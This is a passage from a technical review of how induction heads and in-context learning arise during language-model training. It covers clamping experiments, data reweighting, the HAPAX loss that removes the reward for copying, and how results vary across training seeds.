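| The whole first layer (steps 1 and 2) | Steps 3 to 5 | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
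| Copying (the value part of 3, and 5) | All of the matching | A small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching queries to keys | Nearly smooth |
| All of the matching (1, 2, the query and key parts of 3, and 4) | Copying | Smooth, fastest at the start |

The "iterations" are probably training sequences, since a standard run covered a million sequences in batches of 32, or only about 31,000 weight updates.

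From these curves, Singh and colleagues infer that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change: the first layer, query-key matching, and copying. Earlier work focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy. Singh and colleagues isolated copying and matching, but no run left only the first layer to learn, so they had to infer that it would also develop smoothly.

In another set of runs, which comes close to a matched control, the researchers again fixed a second-layer head's attention pattern but made it less accurate, and left the other heads free to learn. When the head split its attention equally between the right and wrong labels, the sudden drop returned. So fixing a pattern makes learning smooth only if the pattern carries useful information. Attending only to the wrong label was useful enough to give a smooth curve, because the network learned to subtract that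 label from the two available.

Clamps can also have unintended effects. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token greatly slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. The first-layer clamp also made the task slightly easier by keeping apart information that the network normally has to store in the same vector.

### More characters or more labels

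If the subcircuits are distinct, some change in the data should slow one without slowing another. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters in some runs and the number of labels in others. Each increase delayed the phase change in ordinary training, so the ordinary loss curves did not show that the causes differed.

When the researchers clamped parts of the circuit to observe matching and copying separately, adding characters slowed the matching of queries to keys but not copying. Adding labels slowed copying a great deal but did not slow matching. This makes sense, since more characters give the network more images to distinguish and more labels give it more to reproduce. When they clamped only the first layer, they observed matching and copying together. Both changes then slowed learning, so the results did not show which step each change affected.

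The main clamping results held for all five sets of starting weights tested. The data results held for most of them, but in some ordinary runs the network learned with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

### Three numbers multiplied together

A toy model shows how gradual learning can produce a sudden drop. Singh and colleagues use three vectors, but three ordinary numbers are enough. Let a, b and c stand for how well a network performs each part of the circuit, and let the loss be

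L = (1 − abc)² / 2

The loss is zero when the product abc is 1. The gradient on a is

∂L/∂a = −(1 − abc) bc

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the gradient with respect to a has size 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, its size is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, about 90 times as large. Improving a hardly reduces the loss while b and c are small, so a receives almost no training signal.

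If each number changes at a rate equal to the size of its gradient, the times work out as follows.

| Fixed at 1 | Gradient on a at the start | Time for the remaining numbers to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| c | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| b and c | 0.90 | 2.2 |

With nothing fixed, the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.383 in the first 8.1 units of time, then to 0.037 in the next 1.4. All three numbers grow under the same rule throughout, with no change at 8.1, and as each one grows, it increases the gradient on the other two. With b and c fixed, the loss falls fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

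The plateau also gets longer with more parts. If all the numbers equal a small value ε, the loss is about ε² below its value at zero with two parts, but only about ε³ below it with three. Zero is a saddle point, a flat spot from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The toy model explains how a phase change can happen without a sudden event inside the network, and why it disappears when only one part remains to be learned. It does not show that a real induction circuit multiplies three quantities in this way. The evidence for that is that the toy model's curves have a similar shape to the real network's.

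The toy model also shows how checkpoints can mislead. Suppose a researcher trains it normally and, at each checkpoint, sets *b* and *c* to 1 to measure how good *a* has become. This measure also stays flat and then improves suddenly, because *a* received little signal while *b* and *c* were small. The researcher might conclude that networks learn *a* abruptly. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in their network. The loss that remained from copying still dropped suddenly when they corrected the matching at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, but it fell smoothly when they supplied the matching from the start of training.

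### The parts do not start out equal

The toy model treats its three parts alike, but a real circuit might not. Muşat and colleagues studied a similar task with a simplified transformer. They found that three adjustable quantities accounted for the induction head: one for attention to the previous token, one for matching, and one for copying the result to the output. When they allowed only these three to change, training showed much the same sudden drop, slightly earlier, so the drop did not require changes elsewhere in the network.

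They also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order, with copying first, matching second and previous-token attention last. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that training follows the gradient continuously, and that the inputs are neatly separated from one another. Copying can begin immediately because even untrained attention averages everything in the context, including the right label. Untrained first-layer attention also leaves a faint trace of each image at its label, which matching can then use. Once both are in place, previous-token attention gets a strong signal and forms quickly.

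The order is surprising because the second layer uses information supplied by the first, so one might expect the network to learn the first layer first. The proof also implies that the time until the circuit forms grows with the square of the number of image-label pairs in the context, so doubling the context length should roughly quadruple that time. Muşat and colleagues' training runs matched this prediction.

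### Why removing one head shows so little

Singh and colleagues also ablated individual heads at test time in the full network, where all eight second-layer heads had been free to learn. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. A researcher with only these results might conclude that no head mattered much.

The researchers then did the reverse and switched off all but one of the second-layer heads. The strongest head alone gave 98% accuracy, about the same as the other seven together. One of the weaker heads managed 75% by itself. The heads add their contributions, so when one is missing the others make up for it. A knock-out test can therefore show almost no damage even if the missing component can do nearly the whole job alone.

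The first layer had similar backups. It contained three previous-token heads, and when the researchers removed them one at a time, only one seemed to matter much. But when they kept only one and removed the other two, each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

To test whether the network needs several heads to learn the task, the researchers trained it eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven turned off. Every version learned the task, but later than the full network. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for it.

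### Changing the data instead

Clamping requires a researcher to know what each part of the circuit should be doing. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead change how much each token counts in the loss, without intervening on the network's internals. They used a 3-million-parameter language model, again with two layers of attention heads, trained on ordinary text.

To choose the weightings, they measured susceptibilities, which estimate how a part of the model would respond if a token counted slightly more in training. They take a trained model, hold everything except one head fixed, and sample many small random changes to that head's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. For each sample they record φ, the rise in the overall loss L, and ℓ, the loss on the chosen token. The head's susceptibility to that token is

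χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The average of φ indicates how freely the head's weights can vary without harming the model.

The susceptibilities form a table χ with a row for each head and a column for each token. For a small change dh in the token weights, the predicted change in the heads' averages is dμ = χ dh. Wang and Murfet run this backwards. They choose the change they want inside the model and calculate

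dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data. Suppose one unit of extra weight on repeated word pairs changes one head's average by 2, a unit on punctuation changes another's by 0.5, and neither affects the other head. Changing the first average by 1 then takes half a unit on repeated pairs, and changing the second by 1 takes two units on punctuation.

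One of the main patterns in the table linked the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat". Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting. A factor of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming during the 20,000 or so steps of training. Factors of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and more strongly. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a factor of 4 often had three.

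Anyone who knows what an induction head does could have guessed that these tokens matter. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. A comparison with tokens chosen by a simple rule would show how much the measurement adds. The measurement may be more useful for circuits whose purpose nobody has worked out.

The reweighting also had effects beyond its target. Models trained with a factor of 0 responded differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words, and had the highest loss on ordinary text. Removing the reward for repeated pairs also removes anything else the model would have learned from those tokens.

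### The same data can help or hurt

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) quadrupled the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair for only 500 steps, starting at different points in different runs. All the runs, including a control run with normal weighting, had the same starting weights and data order.

Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the circuit's formation or disrupted it. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it made little difference to the timing, and after step 4,000 it made the circuit form sooner. With Wang and Murfet's constant weighting, the later speedup may therefore have more than offset the early harm.

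The product model cannot explain the early delay, because multiplying its loss by 4 makes every gradient four times as large, which could only speed up its learning. A language model must learn many other things at the same time, and pressure to copy too early may interfere with some that the circuit depends on.

### What carries over to larger models

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide the best evidence beyond toy networks in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They estimated which training passages did most to promote induction heads in four Pythia language models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models, removing or duplicating those passages, at most 10% of the total, around the time when the heads normally form. Removing the passages delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same to randomly chosen passages, a matched control that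 Wang and Murfet's experiment lacks, had little effect.

In all of these runs the heads eventually reached similar strength, so the chosen passages affected when the heads formed but were not necessary for them to form. Many of the passages were highly repetitive, such as XML code and strings of gibberish. They were spread evenly through training, which counts against the idea that the phase change happens because the right data suddenly appears. Even when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored 95% of the passages in the critical period, the smallest model's induction heads continued to develop.

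Researchers identified influential passages for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain the models, because of the cost. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does describe an intervention at a similar scale, changing the loss to suppress copying throughout training in models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters.

Clamping will be harder to scale. Singh and colleagues could specify the ideal attention pattern because they knew the right label for every sequence, but in ordinary text, most tokens have no single correct place to attend to. The computation required may be manageable, since isolated subcircuits learn quickly.

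*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters and found that the ability to continue repeated sequences appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens in one and 10 billion in another. But the heads responsible changed substantially during later training. In the third model, the two heads most specialised for induction at the first available checkpoint were more than 150 times above the baseline, and by the end of training they had lost almost all of that specialisation. Ablating heads in the finished model would therefore not reveal the earlier role of these two, and clamping one head throughout training might preserve an arrangement that would normally disappear.

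## Do induction heads bring in-context learning? Removing the reward for copying

Researchers study how induction heads form mainly because these heads may contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a task from text in the prompt, with no change to its weights. This ability lets a user teach a model a new task with a few worked examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. The early evidence came mostly from watching small models train and from switching off heads in trained ones. A later experiment, HAPAX, tested the proposal by training a billion-parameter model with no reward for copying.

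### The claim and its score

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also copy loosely, by finding something similar to the current token and predicting something similar to what followed it. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found an induction head that linked corresponding words in a text that gave the same sentence in English, French and German. Another helped sort word pairs such as "June grape" (a month and a fruit), putting about 65% of its attention on earlier pairs of the right type.

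They wanted a measure of in-context learning that did not depend on a choice of tasks, so they used the loss at two positions in a text. If L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are a model's average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, then

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

A model that uses its context well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so the difference is positive. If L₅₀ is 3.0 and L₅₀₀ is 2.6, the difference is 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The model then typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the other way round, so their better scores are more negative. The name and sign used here come from Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*

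### Three lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues gave these grades to their own evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. "Standard" models have other processing layers besides attention.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, standard | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score rise together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
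| Switching off heads after training | Strong | Medium | Not tested |

The observational evidence covers 34 models, with one training run each. In a narrow window early in training, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whether the model had 13 million or 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such rise.

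The match is too close in too many models to be likely to be chance, but it could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the model may learn to combine heads in different layers during this window, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, most of them twice as far into training as the one before, so events that happened at different times could look simultaneous. The rating of "Medium" for the large models therefore seems generous.

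The smeared-key experiment is a training-time intervention. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the token before, and this normally comes from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues built it into the architecture by mixing each key with its neighbour:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts α to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models showed the jump in token-loss difference, and two-layer models showed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models did.

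This evidence deserves a higher grade than "medium", at least for small models. A one-layer model has no other layers to combine with, so a general ability to combine layers cannot explain its jump. The main weakness is that the change gives every head information about the previous token, which the head may use for purposes other than induction. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether large models rely on the same mechanism.

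Their test-time ablations gave the clearest result. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. But they did no ablations on their full-scale models, and test-time ablations cannot show what a model needed in order to learn.

All three lines of evidence rely on the same score, so they depend on what it measures. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the phase change, and most of the differences involved repeated text. The model became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. They took this as support for their claim, but a score that mainly measured copying would also produce this result.

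The score is incomplete even as a measure of copying. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained models with 162 million parameters and tested them on completing one of 50 random sequences in the prompt. The score levelled off after about 4,000 steps, or less than 2 billion tokens, but accuracy on the copying test stayed low until 10 billion tokens and rose sharply at about 15 billion.

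### Heads that carry the task

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". That word isn't in the prompt, so the model can't produce it by literal copying.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. They identified function-vector heads in three steps:

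1. Give the model prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average the head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Insert the average output from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

A head's function-vector score is this rise, averaged over 37 tasks. In seven of the 12 models studied, the top 2% of heads by this score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score. But the two scores were correlated, so switching off the best induction heads could also switch off some of the best function-vector heads.

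To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads while keeping the best function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on few-example tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still lowered it considerably. But in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads had a larger effect than function-vector heads on the token-loss difference. So the two measures of in-context learning depend on different parts of the model.

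A model might still need induction heads in order to learn, even if it can work without them once trained. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through training and found that many function-vector heads had once scored high for induction, but they saw none change the other way. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler induction heads help the more complex function-vector heads to form.

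Yin and Steinhardt also consider a rival explanation, in which function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more jobs. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Some function-vector heads never scored high for induction, which is a problem for the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

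### Taking copying out of the loss

That is roughly what Kerem Şahin and colleagues did in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They first tried to suppress the heads directly, but these attempts failed. In one, they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, much as the BERT experiment penalised attention to grammar. The pattern weakened, but the model still learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual one. In another, they reset the weights of any head whose induction pattern became too strong, and the 160-million-parameter model formed about three times as many induction heads as normal.

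Training produced copying in one way or another as long as copying lowered the loss, so Şahin and colleagues changed the loss. They named their method HAPAX after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX looks at each pair of neighbouring tokens. If the same pair has already occurred in the context, the method masks the second token of the new pair, meaning that it leaves this token out of the loss. Suppose each word in the following sentence is one token:

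the black cat saw the **black** dog and the **black** **cat** ran

HAPAX masks the three words in bold, because "the black" and "black cat" have occurred before. The second "the" still counts, since "saw the" is new. The model can still read the masked words and use them to predict later ones, but it gains nothing by predicting them correctly. If U is the set of positions that still count, the loss is

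L = −(1/|U|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ ... xₜ₋₁), summed over t in U

Masking removes the reward for copying and also gives the model a reason to avoid copying. After the second "black", an induction head would predict "cat", but the next word is "dog". Whenever a token has occurred before and the next position is unmasked, the right answer is something that has not yet followed that token. Copying is therefore wrong at every remaining position. This affects how to interpret some of the results below.

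The main experiment compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained with the normal loss and one with HAPAX. Both used the Pythia models' settings and shared the same seed. They trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and HAPAX masked 31.7% of those tokens.

### Checking that copying fell

Şahin and colleagues tested copying with 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens, each shown twice. Each model had to predict the last token of the second copy. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower in relative terms than the normal model's.

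The attention patterns changed too. A head's prefix-matching score is the share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head would copy. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% at some point in training, and their scores rose suddenly and then declined. Only one head scored that high in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model made the token to be copied less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

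A model that learns from a third fewer tokens might be worse at copying for that reason alone. To check, the researchers trained a control model, masking the same number of positions in each text but choosing them at random. These are the results at step 5,000.

| Model | Copying accuracy | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

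Masking random positions made almost no difference, so copying fell because of which positions were masked, not because the model received less training signal. However, the researchers ran this control only to step 5,000 and used it to check copying and loss, not accuracy on few-example tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether the lost signal affected those tasks.

Some copying ability also developed after step 5,000. If the normal model stayed near 94%, a 66% reduction would leave the HAPAX model at about 32% by the end.

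### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

The main outcome was accuracy on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of extracting it from the question, such as naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense or translating a word. Each prompt included five examples. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%.

When a task has few possible answers, though, the right one often appears among the examples by chance, so a model can do fairly well by repeating labels. Şahin and colleagues therefore reran the tests with examples that never contained the right answer. The HAPAX model scored 22.1% on these tests and the normal model 15.1%.

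| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Judging whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
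| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Keeping the answer out of the examples favours any model that avoids repeating itself, which HAPAX trains models to do, so the last row doesn't show that HAPAX makes models better at in-context learning. In sentiment classification, which has very few labels, the HAPAX model rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the right label was missing from the examples, while the normal model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The ordinary test has the opposite bias, because it rewards repeating labels.

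The first two rows give the most useful comparisons, because answers there rarely repeat and excluding those that do changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model did better than the normal model on both groups, scoring 78.2% on past tenses compared with 55.3%. These skills evidently do not need a strong ability to copy, or the sudden appearance of many induction heads.

The timing supports the same conclusion. When the examples did not include the answer, accuracy started to rise at about the same time in both models. If these skills needed induction heads to form first, suppressing the heads should have delayed that rise.

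Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model, and switching them off hurt performance on few-example tasks more than switching off heads with high prefix-matching scores did. This counts against a strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, in which function-vector heads can develop only from a full set of working induction heads. A weaker version remains possible, because the model still had a few heads with the induction pattern from which function-vector heads could have developed.

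### The old score, measured again

The experiment also directly tested the token-loss difference. This score jumped early in training in the normal model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse over training in the HAPAX model, even as that model learned to do few-example tasks. Anyone relying on the score would have concluded that the HAPAX model was losing its ability to learn from context.

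Şahin and colleagues then calculated the score only on texts where copying could not have supplied either the 50th or the 500th token. The normal model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its score did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. So the original jump mostly reflects the start of copying. Almost a third of the tokens in the training data complete a pair that has already occurred, so learning to copy should visibly affect the average loss.

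This changes what the earlier evidence supports. The in-context learning score rose when smeared keys let a one-layer model copy, and fell when removing induction heads stopped small models from copying. Both results are still good causal evidence that induction heads improve predictions later in a text, which is how Olsson and colleagues had defined in-context learning, but we can't infer much from either about how a model learns to answer "Cairo".

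### How far the suppression went

HAPAX reduced induction but left one strong prefix-matching head, and in the small networks that Singh and colleagues studied, a single induction head could perform almost the whole task. Some heads may also have a slight tendency towards the induction pattern before training, which appears once information about previous tokens is available. When Şahin and colleagues inserted an early layer's output from a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

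They also trained a stricter version that treats similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It masked 52.5% of tokens and cut copying by 89%. But average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the examples didn't include the answer, both below the normal model's accuracy. Translation accuracy improved, though, to 7.9%.

The overall fall may have occurred because the model lost too much useful training signal, or because many of these tasks need a little copying, which ordinary HAPAX had left intact. Randomly masking 52.5% of tokens for a full run would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the experiment is much better evidence that a model can learn these tasks with weak induction than that it can learn them with none.

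The main comparison also uses only one seed per condition. The reported margins of error describe variation between test questions, not between training runs, so the gap between 19.5% and 20.6% is weak evidence of a difference. Şahin and colleagues trained two more seeds of each model, on different hardware and with a different numerical format. The normal models had eight and nine strong prefix-matching heads, while the HAPAX models had one and two, and accuracy on the few-example tasks again rose at similar times. In a single pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% and the normal model 23.0%. The broad pattern therefore looks fairly robust. But most of these accuracies are low, and harder tasks that only larger models can do may depend on induction in ways that this experiment could not detect.

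### Where induction heads do matter

The best evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads comes from tasks where the answer is in the prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) studied two fully trained models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt labels sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar", and the model must label a new sequence. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

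Switching off the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced accuracy to 59.7%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. In another test, Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads on and blocked only their attention to the tokens that induction would select. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage seems to come from losing the induction pattern itself.

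This fits the HAPAX results. "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt, so the model has to get its answer from the examples. The HAPAX model did badly on similar tasks too. On the ordinary tests of judging whole sentences or passages, where labels often repeat, its accuracy was less than a quarter of the normal model's. It also did worse than the normal model on nearly all the tasks that ask for a word from the prompt. For example, it chose the first of three words correctly 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

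The data experiments of Chen, Luo and Pan are harder to reconcile. Removing or duplicating the passages that promoted induction heads also changed in-context learning, which they call direct causal evidence for a link. But these repetitive passages may also teach a model other ways of using context, so they could have caused both changes separately. Chen, Luo and Pan also used small models, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more for few-example tasks in the smallest models than in larger ones.

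Other heads may do most of the loose matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, switching off the ordinary heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Switching off the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. With 32 of the ordinary heads switched off, the model paraphrased a sentence that it had been copying word for word.

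Concept heads might begin as ordinary induction heads. Feucht and colleagues saw signs of this in OLMo-2-7B, where some of the best concept heads had earlier been good at copying single tokens, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. In the HAPAX experiment, concept heads reached similar scores with and without the reward for copying.

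## Repeating a run with different seeds: which findings survive chance

A small gap between two runs, like the one in the main HAPAX comparison, means little until researchers know how much ordinary runs differ. They find out by repeating the run with new seeds. Sometimes they also find that a skill appears in only some of the runs.

### What a seed changes

Besides the starting weights and the data order, a seed can change the training sequences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software for the Pythia models shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so each seed produces sequences that no other run sees. To separate the effects of the weights and the data, researchers give each its own seed and change only one seed.

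Changing the seed is an experiment on the seed, but the resulting differences in internal structures are only natural variation. A link between a structure and a skill across seeds is therefore only a correlation, as in the bracket example, even if the seeds are chosen at random. In a drug trial, a coin toss affects only who gets the drug, whereas a seed affects every part of the network.

Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds is a choice about what to explain, because it treats differences between runs as noise. Averaging is reasonable if all the runs are similar, but misleading if they fall into distinct groups.

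### Ten seeds at five sizes

PolyPythias, a collection of language models, makes such comparisons possible. Van der Wal and colleagues retrained five Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each. With the originals, this gives ten runs at each size. Every run has 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints.

Most runs with the same model size developed similarly. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to improve around step 1,000 in nearly all of them, and information about grammar and word meaning became readable from the models' internal signals on a similar timetable.

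Similar accuracy did not mean identical answers, though. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of four-choice questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of them. So even when an average score is stable across seeds, a finding about one question may not be.

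Two of the 50 runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had sudden spikes in the loss and drops in accuracy. The researchers looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. With only ten runs per size, this test is strict and may have missed milder outliers, because a very bad run also increases the standard deviation. If two runs in ten were equally bad, neither could be more than two standard deviations from the average.

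The weights of the two outlier runs showed warning signs long before accuracy fell. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the average size of its weights, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers went back to earlier ones. The time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy at this size, but that figure comes from fitting several quantities to only ten runs, two of which were unusually poor. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict reliably.

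The consistency of the other runs limits what the collection can show about causes. At 160 million parameters, for example, the first change of state came at about step 2,000 with every seed. If an event happens at the same time in every run, its timing cannot correlate with anything that differs between runs. This problem may also have affected the 25 MultiBERTs. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that linking these changes of state to the formation of circuits such as induction heads may require interventions.

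### Separating the weights from the data order

The collection also includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters. Three were meant to change only the data order, and three only the starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked the saved checkpoints and found that the second group does not change only the starting weights.

At step 0, the three "weight-seed" runs had different weights from the original model, as intended. At step 1, their weights matched the original's exactly, so something had overwritten them. To confirm that the finished models descended from the replacement weights, Tang and colleagues examined the weights reserved for tokens that never occur in the data. Training shrinks these weights without changing their direction, and in the finished models they still pointed in the same direction as the original's.

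The three runs nevertheless ended about as far from the original model as the runs with a different data order. Tang and colleagues traced an early difference to the optimizer's running statistics. The software seems to have calculated the first gradient from the new weights, then restored the old weights but kept the statistics. The leftover statistics changed the next update, and the runs drifted apart.

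The error affects research that relied on these runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training, and suggested that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights. But its "weight" comparison was between runs with the same starting weights, so it provides little evidence about the effect of changing them. The data-order runs are still useful for studying the effect of data order, because they share the original run's starting weights and use a different data order, although not the ones described in the release.

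Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different starting weights but the original data order, and used them to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that appears unrelated to it. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. They counted transfer as clear if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

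| What teacher and student shared before fine-tuning | Students showing clear transfer | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was possible in every case, but sharing starting weights helped much more than sharing the data order. Because the researchers set both inputs, this is evidence of their causal effects. This evidence is less precise than the table suggests because the new models also ran on different hardware from the originals.

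Reusing the same seeds does not always reproduce a run, because hardware also affects training. Tang and colleagues retrained the original model with the same seeds and software version, but on eight graphics processors instead of 32. This changed the order in which the processors added numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models trained on different data orders.

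In fine-tuning, starting weights and data order seem to affect performance about equally. Dodge and colleagues concluded this in 2020, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao and colleagues studied emergent capabilities, skills that seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. Most plots of these skills show one run per size, so they don't show how results vary between seeds. To measure that variation, they trained small transformers at each size with 200 seeds on addition and 250 on counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

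At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, with runs that could handle the longer numbers in one and runs that could not in the other. As models got larger, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose fairly smoothly. But the most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one.

An invented example shows how this affects a plot with one run per size. Suppose that a failed run always scores 5.

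| Model size | Chance of success | Score of a successful run | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 60 | 16 |
| Medium | 40% | 70 | 31 |
| Large | 60% | 80 | 50 |
| Very large | 80% | 90 | 73 |

The average rises steadily. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the three larger sizes. There is a 4% chance that all four runs succeed and the scores climb smoothly from 60 to 90. In another 39% of cases, the score falls at least once as the models get larger. Zhao and colleagues found real examples of both a sharp jump and a nearly straight line on the counting task by picking their most extreme seeds.

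Model size still matters. Models with too few layers or attention heads never succeeded at the longer problems, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once models passed a minimum size. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be.

To check whether right-or-wrong scoring had produced the clusters, Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The addition runs still formed two clusters.

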